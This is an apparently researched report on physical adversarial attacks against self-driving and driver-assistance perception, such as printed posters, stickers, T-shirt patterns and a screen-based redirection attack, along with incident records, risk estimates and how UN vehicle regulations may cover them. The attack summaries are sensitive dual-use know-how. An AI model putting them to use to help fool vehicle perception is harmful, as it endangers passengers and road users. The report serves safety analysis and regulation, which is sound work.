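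Three runs per combination is also a small sample. An attack that works 30% of the time would fail all three runs about a third of the time. Still, the 28 unsuccessful combinations add up to 84 failed runs, so it is unlikely that many of these attacks work often.

Finally, the test measured what the car displayed, not how it drove. If an attack hides a stop sign, the driver of a car that only displays signs loses a reminder, but a car that brakes for stop signs by itself could drive straight through the junction.

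### An appearing attack on two more cars

If cars store signs in this way, appearing attacks should work better than hiding attacks, and a later test of an appearing attack found a very high success rate. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce pictures that a detector identifies as a road sign but most people don't. The team designed the pictures, called DiffSign, using a public detector and printed them as posters 60 cm wide. Two of the team's members also worked on the four-car study.

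The team drove two production cars past the posters, ten times for each scenario, with the poster either straight ahead or to the side. A false 5 km/h speed limit or "Children Crossing" sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs. Between runs, the team moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that a sign stored during one run could not count in the next.

This result shows that an attacker without access to a car's software can reliably make at least two car models report a false sign. It doesn't prove that memory made the difference, because DiffSign is also a newer and stronger attack. In daylight, its speed-limit version already fooled the detector it was designed on in about 98% of frames, so memory could add little.

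The disguise was less convincing. When Ma and colleagues showed images to 121 people, 21% thought the DiffSign pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. But only 41% thought a DiffSign picture was likely to appear in daily life, so a passer-by might well find the poster odd without guessing its purpose.

Like the four-car study, this one measured only the display. The team points out that a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could cause sudden braking, but didn't test whether either car would slow down.

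### From wrong perception to wrong driving

A large perception error on recorded video doesn't show what the car would have done. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, studied the network that openpilot uses to judge the distance to the car ahead. They altered the part of the image showing that car in recorded driving videos. When the car was within 20 metres, the strongest attack caused an average error of 34.45 metres, compared with 0.30 metres for random noise. These attacks were changes to image files, not printed patches. The recordings also stayed the same whatever the software decided, so the test couldn't show whether the car would have braked in time.

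Closed-loop tests, in which the vehicle's actions change what its camera records next, deal with the second problem. If the car brakes, it approaches the sign more slowly and gets more frames in which to detect it.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested earlier stop-sign attacks on a complete driving system in simulation. They first filmed printed signs outdoors from 45 to 4 metres away and measured how often research detectors missed them. They then applied these rates to a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking software. The best attack hid the sign in 71% of frames, but at 25 to 35 mph, the usual range for roads with stop signs, the car did not cross the stop line in any run.

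The braking distance explains this result. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Under one of the attacks, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, which was enough for the car to track the sign and brake. Errors closer to the sign made no difference because the car was already braking.

The group then redesigned the attacks around the distances that matter, where the car would normally see the sign and still has room to brake. They also corrected an assumption in the earlier designs, which gave every apparent size of the sign equal weight. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. A car moving at a constant speed v, with a camera that takes η frames a second, therefore records this many frames for each pixel of width:

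$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta f L}{v s^2}$$

Most frames show the sign small and far away. With both changes, the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average, up from zero. The earlier attacks therefore failed largely because of how researchers had designed them, and a more careful attacker could avoid those failures.

The reassuring result for the older attacks was also limited to stop signs. The group tested a published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians from a detector. At 35 mph, even the original version led to simulated collisions in 60% to 100% of runs, depending on the detector.

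The simulation may have favoured the car by dropping detections at random, frame by frame, at the measured rate. Real misses tend to come in runs, and tracking software stops tracking an object only after several misses in a row. But the simulated car relied on its camera to detect signs and had no stored map that could have told it where to stop.

### Stopping a car is easier than steering it

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) also studied what happens after the network makes a mistake. They took three driving programs from a public competition, ran them unmodified in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and placed patches in the simulated street. They designed the attacks using details of each program's neural network, but no knowledge of its other software.

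Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs. Changing the car's steering was much harder. The patches made the network plan a path in the wrong direction, but the car didn't follow it. Two of the programs, TCP and NEAT, have a rule that overrides the planned path if it differs too much from the next GPS point on the route. On TCP, the steering attack succeeded only after the researchers switched this rule off. The rule alone made steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of places in the simulated town. On NEAT, the attack failed even with the rule off, probably because of the controller that turns the planned path into steering commands.

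Steering attacks can still work on systems without such a check. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) recounts a road-pattern attack on lane-centring software in which the car left its lane before a driver would have had time to react. Software that only keeps a car between lane markings may have no planned route to check against.

An attack also has to fool the detector for long enough to change how the car drives. In simulations by Ma and colleagues, a false stop sign made with DiffSign stopped the car in all ten runs, while false signs made with older methods never did. The detector recognised the DiffSign version from about 30 metres away, but the older designs only from close up, when the car had little time left to respond.

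*Dynamic Deception* (Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a simulated car would mistake a flower pattern on pedestrians' T-shirts for a stop sign. One pedestrian wearing the pattern never stopped the car in ten runs, partly because a T-shirt is smaller than a road sign. Two people standing still, each wearing half of the pattern, didn't stop it either. When the pair walked along the pavement at about the car's speed, they stayed in view for longer, and the car came to a full stop in up to half of the runs. An attack like this needs slow traffic, and the two halves have to line up from the camera's point of view.

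### Changing where a car goes

Most researchers in this field try to cause a crash, a sudden stop or a traffic violation. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes JackZebra, a system designed to take a car to the wrong destination while it keeps driving normally. The attacker drives in front of the victim's car with a screen on the back of their own vehicle. A rear-facing camera tracks how the victim's car responds, and software changes the picture on the screen during the attack to correct that car's course, which is not possible with a printed patch.

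In the CARLA simulator, the attack brought the car to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes with each of two driving programs. It succeeded less often on longer routes, falling from 12 or 13 of 13 routes with one junction, depending on the program, to 10 of 13 with three junctions. A separate test ran one route under 14 combinations of weather and light. The attack failed to complete the route in three of them, two with heavy rain and one with low sun reflecting off the attacker's vehicle.

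One of the two programs was TCP, which had resisted printed steering patches in the competition study. The two teams used different versions of TCP and of the simulator, so it isn't clear why the results differed. Continuous correction could be part of the reason. The timing of the attack could also matter, because a car at a junction has several legitimate directions to choose from and the attacker only needs to change which one it takes.

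The physical evidence is much more limited. Sun and colleagues used a small model car indoors, with a phone as the screen on the vehicle in front. They programmed the car to go straight, but the pictures on the phone turned its wheels left and right as intended. This shows that the pictures can work when a camera views them on a real screen, but not that anyone could use them to redirect a full-size car through a city.

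### Robotaxis

None of the experiments on production cars or in simulators involved a robotaxi. Sun and colleagues mention Waymo and Baidu's Apollo Go as examples of what is at stake, but they tested neither. The production-car studies tested sign displays in human-driven cars, and most of the simulated vehicles steered by camera, sometimes with GPS.

These results don't apply directly to robotaxis. A robotaxi that checks signs against a stored map might reject a false stop sign that fooled a camera-only program, but it has no driver who could notice that the sign is a poster and keep going. An attack that causes an unnecessary stop may be the most realistic one to test first, since such attacks worked on all three competition programs and a cautious system is likely to brake when its sensors disagree.

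## How likely is anyone to carry out such an attack?

Because there is so little data on attackers, researchers have tried to judge how likely each kind of attack is by how easy it would be. There is also a growing record of people interfering with robotaxis and street cameras, mostly with traffic cones, saws and paint.

### Ranking attacks by ease

In *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, a University of California report, Chakraborty and Chen (2024) published what they call the first quantitative risk assessment of physical attacks on automated cars. They set out to estimate "daily-life risk", the likelihood that someone will use a given type of attack in real life. This definition leaves out how much harm the attack would do, which engineers usually include in risk.

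They sorted the attacks in 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 into eight types and listed seven criteria that could affect an attacker's choice. They have not yet scored four of these: the knowledge the attacker needs, how often the attack works, how well it copes with different weather and light, and whether researchers tested it on a component, in simulation or on a whole vehicle. The published score multiplies the other three, which are deployability (D), stealthiness (S) and cost (C):

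$$\text{Risk} = D \times S \times C$$

Each criterion gets a value of 1, 2/3 or 1/3, and higher values favour the attacker. A cheap attack therefore gets 1 for cost.

| Type of attack | Deployability | Stealthiness | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image of a road object | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage covering a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped 3D object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
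| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Projected light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Sound | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

Attackers are most likely to use printed images, because anyone with a printer can make a poster of a pedestrian, put it up by the road and pass it off as an advertisement. A patch costs just as little, but its noise-like pattern looks odd. Camouflage also looks odd, and it takes more work because it has to cover a whole vehicle. Attackers are least likely to use lasers, although lasers work well in experiments. The equipment for one laser attack costs about $10,000, is hard to carry and would be visible to everyone on the street.

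Chakraborty and Chen chose these values and describe them as subjective. A score of 1 doesn't mean an attack is certain to happen. The 27-fold gap between printed images and lasers comes from the decision to use thirds, not from any data about attackers. Parts of the ranking are also fragile. 3D objects would tie with patches if their cost were rated medium instead of high. Cost ratings can also go out of date quickly, as with the $20 heat lamp that Bhupathiraju and colleagues later used on thermal cameras.

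The top of the ranking still looks plausible. It agrees with the later success of printed posters against two production cars.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, apply the risk procedure from the car industry's security standard. In one of their scenarios, a sticker on a vehicle makes another car's network classify the road as empty. They rate the impact as high, because the car could crash, and the feasibility as medium, because the attacker has to get close. The overall risk is high. This rating is also a matter of judgement, and "high" could mean one attack a year or one in a decade.

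### What the public record contains

A search of the AI Incident Database, the OECD's incident monitor, a sample of recalls and news coverage up to December 2026 found no malicious use of an adversarial pattern or a false sensor signal against a vehicle in ordinary traffic. It found demonstrations, ordinary software errors and a good deal of vandalism.

In 2019, Tencent researchers used stickers to mislead a Tesla. The AI Incident Database listed the demonstration as *Incident 159*, but its editors later downgraded it to an "issue" because it didn't meet their current criteria.

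In the closest case on a robotaxi, a content creator got Waymo cars to stop by wearing a T-shirt with a picture of a stop sign, according to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024). The OECD's monitor lists this as a hazard because it caused no reported harm. It was a printed-image attack, the kind Chakraborty and Chen ranked highest, and it needed no machine learning.

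Reports on two Waymo recalls describe problems with how the cars drove, and neither mentions an attacker. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. *Waymo recalls nearly 4,500 robotaxis, suspends U.S. highway service after regulatory ban* (AiSeek, 2026) describes a later software recall over cars stopping after a hand gesture.

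This is weaker evidence than it may seem. According to *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025), the AI Incident Database relies on contributors and on reports from established media. It will therefore miss an attack that no journalist hears about. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists manipulated inputs among the incidents that lack clear methods of detection and attribution. If a car misses a sign because of a patch on it, the error looks like any other missed sign unless someone keeps the images and inspects the sign before the patch comes off.

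Fields with more attackers offer some guidance. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reviews attacks on machine-learning systems in use. One study it cites looked at web pages that criminals had built to get past a phishing detector. On a few pages, the criminals had tried to fool the model, but they used blurring, cropping and misspelling rather than any published adversarial method. In another case, two fraudsters in China used photographs and a deepfake app to get past facial recognition and issue fake tax invoices. They fed the images in through a modified phone that bypassed its camera, so this was not a physical attack. Both cases suggest that attackers with something to gain will fool a model if they have to, using the simplest method that works.

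### Cones in Denver

The best-documented interference with robotaxis in 2026 is even cruder. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who pulls in front of Waymo cars, boxes them in with cones and throws eggs at them. *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (Police1, 2026) adds that his car belongs to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride service, which suggests a possible motive. Waymo put the cost of the incidents at roughly $2,000. The district attorney's office declined to press charges because it saw no damage, but it is still collecting evidence.

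The cone in front of the car is real, and the software correctly treats it as marking a closed area. Placing it there exploits the car's caution, so a more accurate detector would not help. The T-shirt does cause a perception error, because the car mistakes a picture of a sign for a real one. An adversarial pattern also causes an error, but one that a person looking at the same object would not expect. Only the T-shirt and the adversarial pattern belong in a robustness test, and the record contains no malicious attack on a car using either.

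Crude interference can still be dangerous. In *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, Barmann (2026) reports a case of vandalism that put a Waymo passenger in grave danger. A pattern that only stopped a car could put a passenger in the same danger.

### A car wrap with a real motive

Some people are willing to use adversarial patterns to avoid surveillance. In August 2026 Bill Swearingen, a security professional, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock Safety camera at the Def Con hacking conference. Flock's cameras read number plates and record other details of passing cars for the police. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes Swearingen as wanting people to be able to "opt out of being tracked". He had spent a year on the project at home, run about 31 million tests and beaten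 all 11 open-source detectors he tried.

Swearingen said the test had proved the wrap effective, but Carscoops' later *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera still detected the Yaris when only its body was wrapped. The camera was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped car was a vehicle, and Swearingen said it saves a picture only when its confidence is above 75%. It failed to trigger only after the team had covered the windows too, which blocked the driver's view. Any person would also notice a car covered this way.

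Most people who object to Flock surveillance cameras choose simpler methods than adversarial attacks. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) found reports of vandalism in at least 36 states. People have stolen the cameras, sawn through their poles, painted them and shot at them. One man in Minnesota blocks his local camera with a sign taped to a roof rake.

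The project still matters for cars because it shows that a determined outsider can get white-box access to a product in use, at least when the manufacturer leaves the model file readable. *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports that Swearingen took apart the model file that Flock ships on its cameras, so he didn't have to guess what model they use.

According to the same article, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 for clothing with Swearingen's patterns by early September. These buyers want to hide from cameras rather than cars, but a pattern that defeats many person detectors might also defeat a car's. An older T-shirt pattern has already led to collisions in simulation. It is unknown whether Swearingen's clothes affect any real car. If they do, the first person injured by an adversarial pattern could be someone who chose to wear it, with no attacker involved.

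### Why not just knock the sign over?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known case that attackers will not bother with adversarial patterns. Someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can knock it over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, from any angle and on every make of car, whereas a computed sticker takes expertise and may not work on the model the car uses. Similarly, someone who wants to cause a crash could throw a rock from a bridge.

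Another part of their argument bears more directly on regulation. A car already has to cope with signs that blow over in the wind and T-shirts with road signs on them, and if it can handle a missing sign safely, then a sticker that hides the sign adds little danger. This is convincing for stop signs, but less so for pedestrians and other vehicles, because a car can't use a stored map to locate them.

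Defenders of the research reply that one pattern can work on a whole fleet. Steve Povolny, who led McAfee's research on road signs, warned of a "rolling fleet of interconnected computers" in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Cars of the same model usually run the same software, so a patch that fools one will probably fool the rest. But a fallen sign affects every brand, and a patch doesn't spread by itself as malware can. Someone has to put up each copy, and it affects only the cars that pass. Patches do save design work, since one skilled person can publish a pattern for thousands of others to print.

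A pattern can also leave human drivers unaffected. A missing stop sign puts every driver at risk, and someone will probably report it. If a pattern makes only one company's cars misread the sign, people keep stopping as usual and the pattern stays in place. This would suit an attacker with a grudge against that company. The advantage is greatest for an attacker who wants to cause a crash, since someone who only wants to stop robotaxis can already use traffic cones.

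The attack is also difficult to trace. The abstract of the 2018 sticker paper, reproduced in Schneier's *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (2017), describes patterns that imitate vandalism or art so that casual observers overlook them. Gilmer and colleagues accept that this disguise gives an attacker deniability and more time, but point out that few attackers strictly need it. The man in Denver has acted openly about 30 times without facing charges. Secrecy matters much more to someone planning to injure people, for whom a sticker that looks like graffiti has an advantage over a rock.

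Preparing the attack is another obstacle. Eykholt and colleagues argue that published attacks skip the stage at which an attacker probes the target, and that this probing is easy to notice. When they monitored queries to a small image classifier, simple detectors caught the attacker in 51% to 94% of trials, depending on the detector and the attack. Monitoring works for an online service, where every query can be monitored. It protects a car less, since an attacker can buy or rent one and test patches in private.

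Overall, Gilmer and colleagues' argument fits the record so far. The replies identify a narrower group of attackers who would prefer a pattern: those who want to cause serious harm, hit one company's vehicles and avoid being caught. No one knows how many such people there are. The motives are different in health care, where money may depend on what a scan appears to show.

### A rough estimate of the harm

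The expected number of injuries a year is the product of three quantities:

$$H = N \times s \times p$$

N is the number of attempts in a year, s is the share of attempts that change what the whole vehicle does, and p is the chance that a successful attempt injures someone. An attempt is one car approaching one altered object.

If there are 1,000 attempts a year, s is 6.67% and p is 1%, the expected harm is 1,000 × 0.0667 × 0.01, or about 0.7 injuries a year. The number of attempts is arbitrary and the value of p is a guess. The value of s comes from the four-car test by Wang, Xie and colleagues, and concerns displays rather than driving.

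| Attempts a year (N) | Success rate (s) | Injury per success (p) | Expected injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.67% | 1% | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 6.67% | 1% | 0.7 |
| 100,000 | 6.67% | 1% | 67 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 6.67% | 10% | 6.7 |

Even if every attempt succeeded, the estimate would rise only 15-fold. Experiments could narrow s further, and crash data could help with p. But no experiment can measure N, the number of attempts per year, which could be close to zero or in the hundreds of thousands. A single patch on a sign that 1,000 cars pass in a day would produce as many attempts in that day as the estimate assumes for the year. The quantities also affect one another, since more people will try an attack once they have seen it work.

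The safety record puts only a loose limit on how likely such an attack is. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Waymo has driven more than 270 million driverless miles and adds another 4 million each week. If none of those miles included an injury from a physical adversarial attack, a standard statistical rule puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the injury rate at about 3/n, where n is the number of miles driven. Here that is one injury per 90 million miles, or about 2.3 a year at Waymo's current mileage, so even a clean record would not rule out two such injuries a year.

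The rule also assumes that the rate stays constant, but attack methods can spread quickly. Anderson found social media full of videos on how to saw through a camera pole, and a printable pattern would be just as easy to share.

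## What do vehicle regulations and standards require today?

Outside the United States, two United Nations regulations matter most. Regulation 155 (R155) covers cybersecurity and already applies to new cars in the European Union and Japan, including human-driven ones. Regulation 185 (R185) covers automated driving systems and will probably enter into force at the end of January 2027. Under both, the manufacturer identifies the risks and argues that it has dealt with them, so how far they cover physical attacks depends largely on whether an altered road sign or a false sensor signal is a risk the manufacturer must identify.

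### How a car gets cybersecurity approval

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the cybersecurity rules for vehicles. Many countries outside Europe also use UNECE's vehicle rules. An authority first audits the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, which is its processes for finding and treating risks during development, production and throughout the vehicles' use. The certificate lasts up to three years. The authority also has to approve each type of vehicle separately after the audit.

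To get a vehicle type approved, the manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" (paragraph 7.3.3), protect the vehicle with proportionate measures (7.3.4) and test whether those measures work (7.3.6). The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, but only by sampling, focusing on the risks rated high in the assessment.

R155 sets no standard attacks and no minimum score, so the scrutiny a threat gets depends on the manufacturer's own risk rating. If a manufacturer rates stickers on stop signs as a high risk, it must add and test a countermeasure, such as checking each sign against a stored map. The authority will probably test it too. If the manufacturer rates the risk as low, it may decide that no countermeasure is proportionate. It then has no countermeasure to test, and the authority has little reason to include stickers in its sample.

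Either rating would be defensible today. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner rated a similar attack as high risk. A manufacturer could support a lower rating by citing the test on four production cars, in which 28 of 30 combinations of attack and sign function had no effect.

### Does R155 already cover a sticker on a sign?

Annex 5 of R155 lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, with examples. No entry mentions an altered road sign or a pattern designed to mislead a neural network, but two cover related threats. Entry 16.3 is "Interference with short range wireless systems or sensors". Entry 32.1 includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, and its example is using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor.

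There is a good argument that the regulation covers stickers anyway. The annex is only a baseline, since paragraph 7.3.3 also requires the manufacturer to consider "any other relevant risk". R155 defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may lead to harm, so a threat need not involve breaking into the software. The magnet is a physical attack of the same general kind as a sticker. It changes what a sensor measures, and the electronics then work normally on a false reading. Another entry, 4.1, covers false satellite-navigation messages, which also mislead a vehicle from outside. If a manufacturer hasn't done an exhaustive assessment, the authority must refuse approval. Researchers have published attacks on road signs since 2017, so it would be difficult to call the risk unknown.

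R155 can also be read as excluding physical attacks on road signs. It defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a road sign is not a component of the car. Paragraph 7.3.3 does extend the assessment to interactions with external systems, but R155 defines a system as a set of components that carries out a function, and a painted metal sign hardly fits that definition. The regulation never defines "cyber threat", so a manufacturer could reasonably give the term its ordinary meaning of an attack through software or a network.

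The position of the two entries in the annex also supports this narrower reading. Entry 16.3 is under a heading about vehicle connectivity, together with remote keys and telematics. The words "short range wireless" may apply to "sensors" as well as "systems", in which case the entry covers radar but not an ordinary camera. Entry 32.1 is under physical manipulation of the vehicle's own systems, so it seems to cover only attacks in which the attacker touches the car.

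The countermeasures in the annex are poorly suited to stickers. For entry 16.3, R155 prescribes security controls on systems with remote access, and for 32.1, measures against unauthorised access. Neither would help a camera read an altered sign. However, paragraph 7.3.4 requires the manufacturer to find another measure whenever the listed one is irrelevant or insufficient. The annex suggests a suitable one, comparing data from different sources, as a possible defence against manipulated sensor data, but in an entry about tampering with a vehicle's monitoring data.

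The fit varies a lot between attacks:

| Attack | Nearest entry in Annex 5 | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Tape over a camera or lidar | 32.1, manipulating information that a sensor collects | Well, since the attacker alters the vehicle's own sensor |
| False radar echoes | 16.3, interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Well, since radar uses radio waves |
| Laser pulses into a lidar, or a heat lamp aimed at a thermal camera | 16.3 | Only if "sensors" includes sensors that don't use radio |
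| Sticker on a road sign | None | Only as "any other relevant risk" |
| Pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt | None | Only as "any other relevant risk" |

A manufacturer would find it hard to justify leaving sensor-signal attacks out of its assessment, but it could still argue for leaving out altered signs. An authority that accepted an assessment without altered signs would not clearly be breaking the regulation.

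### What would follow if a sticker counted as a cyberattack

Whether a sticker counts as a cyberattack affects data recording as well as the risk assessment. Paragraph 7.3.7 requires vehicles to have measures to detect and prevent cyberattacks and to provide data for analysing them. If a sticker counts, a car that runs a stop sign should have kept enough camera data for an investigator to see what was on the sign. That would help investigators distinguish a sign missed because of a patch from any other missed sign, since the two look the same in the incident record.

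It would also create a privacy problem, because cameras record people as well as road signs. R155 requires a manufacturer's monitoring to respect the privacy of owners and drivers, but the people in front of the car have no chance to consent.

Manufacturers must also report to the authority at least once a year on new attacks and confirm that their countermeasures still work. If the authority finds the reports inadequate, it can withdraw the certificate for the management system. For stickers, this reporting could be more useful than a test before sale because new patterns will appear throughout a car's life, but it depends on someone noticing them.

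A camera and its recognition software may come from one company and end up in several brands of car. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, explains that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under R155. They have to identify the risks in their supply chain and pass security requirements on to the relevant suppliers. So if a camera misreads a sign with an adversarial patch on it, every brand that uses the camera has to address the weakness in its own approval file, and each may rate it differently.

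R155 has a way to resolve such differences. Before an authority grants its first approval, it must share its assessment method with the other authorities through a common database. If they disagree, the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles must agree on a common interpretation, which all of them have to follow. That could settle the status of stickers without changing the regulation's text.

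The UN's expert group on vehicle cybersecurity has mostly dealt with other questions this year. According to summaries on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, these included modified vehicles, approval of individual components and which authority should issue certificates. The group did invite its members in September to consider a general update of Annex 5. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in the same month the working party approved a supplement clarifying R155's scope, so the argument about scope may soon depend on different wording.

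### The new UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, R185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26). Their requirements are largely the same, but their legal effects differ. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that UN regulations such as R185 bind the countries that apply them, mostly those that use type approval, and that these countries recognise each other's approvals. A global technical regulation is a template for national law. It also covers countries such as the United States, China and Canada, but each must decide whether to adopt it.

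Both cover Level 3 systems, which let the driver look away on a motorway but may prompt them to take over again, and higher levels of automation. Neither covers driver-assistance systems, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* also reports. Most of the real cars in the attack experiments so far had only driver assistance or a sign display, so the new rules would not apply to them.

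R185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the agreement that the regulation was still a draft. It becomes binding unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier estimate of about a month. Even once the regulation is in force, a country can choose not to apply it.

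GTR 26 doesn't need this waiting period, but it places no duty on manufacturers until a country adopts all or part of it. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), each country is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of the text. A country that finds it can't do so tells the forum why.

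The European Union already has its own type-approval rules for the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The European Commission (2022) set these rules and amended them this March through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). Inside Global Tech expects the EU to incorporate R185 into them soon.

### What a manufacturer has to show under R185

The new rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on a safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting once vehicles are on the road, according to the forum's discussions as reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They set no single performance figure that a vehicle must reach, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes.

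The authority audits the safety management system, which is how the company organises its safety work. According to draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the auditor looks at the safety policy, the training plans, the qualifications of people who make safety decisions, and the channels through which staff pass on information. A good system makes it more likely that someone will raise the subject of adversarial patterns, but the auditor can't tell from it whether the car can cope with one.

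Manufacturers still have to test the system in simulation, on a closed track and on public roads. They must also show that their simulations are credible, which matters for attacks because a simulated patch can behave differently from a printed one. They then write the safety case, which has to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

Once vehicles are in use, the manufacturer monitors them and reports significant safety events. UN News adds that each vehicle must have a data storage system for automated driving. Whether the data would reveal an attack depends on what the system saves. A picture of a stop sign that the car missed would be much more helpful than a record that the car didn't detect it.

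### Where an attack could enter the safety case

Cybersecurity rules are one possible route to addressing physical adversarial attacks. According to Inside Global Tech, vehicles must have cybersecurity and software-update capabilities. If an authority interprets these requirements in line with R155, the same uncertainty about altered signs applies. GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026) reports that the UN's cybersecurity experts agreed in June to review these provisions, and the subject was on their agenda again in September.

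The required analysis of driving scenarios could also cover physical attacks, because it has to include "reasonably foreseeable conditions". Damaged signs and graffiti are clearly foreseeable. So is a stop sign on a T-shirt, since someone has already used one to stop Waymo cars in Arizona. A sticker computed to fool a perception system is foreseeable because anyone can read about it, but a manufacturer could argue that the term refers to what a vehicle is likely to meet. No one has recorded a malicious use of such a sticker in ordinary traffic.

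The most promising route may be the rules' requirement that an ADS be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A person can usually still read a stop sign with a small sticker on it, and false lidar pulses don't affect people. A car that fails in either situation does worse than a careful driver would, regardless of who caused the problem or why. This standard is also fair to robotaxis when someone blocks them with traffic cones, because a careful human driver would stop for the cones too.

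The comparison is a much weaker test if the manufacturer makes it over all driving at once. Suppose careful drivers injure ten people over a certain distance and an ADS injures four. If attacks cause one more injury, the ADS still injures half as many people as the careful drivers. Comparing each situation separately would expose the ADS's vulnerability to attacks.

The regulation doesn't seem to settle which comparison to use. A proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the human driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it and could choose among several methods, none presumed better than the others. A manufacturer could therefore choose the overall comparison, and an authority that wanted more detail would have to ask for it.

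Stored maps will probably feature in many safety cases, since a car can use a map to locate a stop sign that its camera has missed. This argument is becoming harder to make for some new systems. Japan has raised the subject of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, Japan's paper lists less dependence on detailed maps among the benefits and difficulty in tracing the cause of an accident among the drawbacks. A car with such a system could have fewer independent checks against a false sign, and an investigator would find it harder to establish that the sign had caused an accident.

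### The guidance for authorities

A guidance and interpretation document will accompany both sets of rules. The working party sent it to the forum's November 2026 meeting, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Its topics include driving in normal, critical and failure situations, interactions with users, test environments, the structure of the safety case and monitoring after sale. None of these topics is specific to attacks, but a manufacturer could address an altered sign under critical situations or in the safety case.

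The guidance can clarify the rules, but GlobalAutoRegs notes that it adds no requirements and that only the regulations are authoritative. Its examples can still make a difference. The rules require vehicles to avoid collisions with "safety-relevant objects", and the draft guidance gives a non-exhaustive list of examples. One proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would add children and animals. Its supporters argue that naming children removes ambiguity for companies writing safety cases, even though a car obviously may not ignore a child. The argument for naming altered signs is stronger because they are a far less obvious case.

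### How the industry standards treat intent

Manufacturers use industry standards for much of the work needed to get an approval. R155 mentions three, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434, as examples of what an approval authority's staff should know.

ISO 26262 deals only with malfunctions, so it leaves out the sticker whatever the intent behind it.

ISO 21448 covers a sign damaged by graffiti but excludes attacks, so whether it applies to an altered sign depends on the intent of the person who altered it. Making detectors handle ordinary graffiti would still help against a pattern computed to fool them, because a detector that copes with many kinds of damaged sign has fewer weaknesses for an attacker to exploit.

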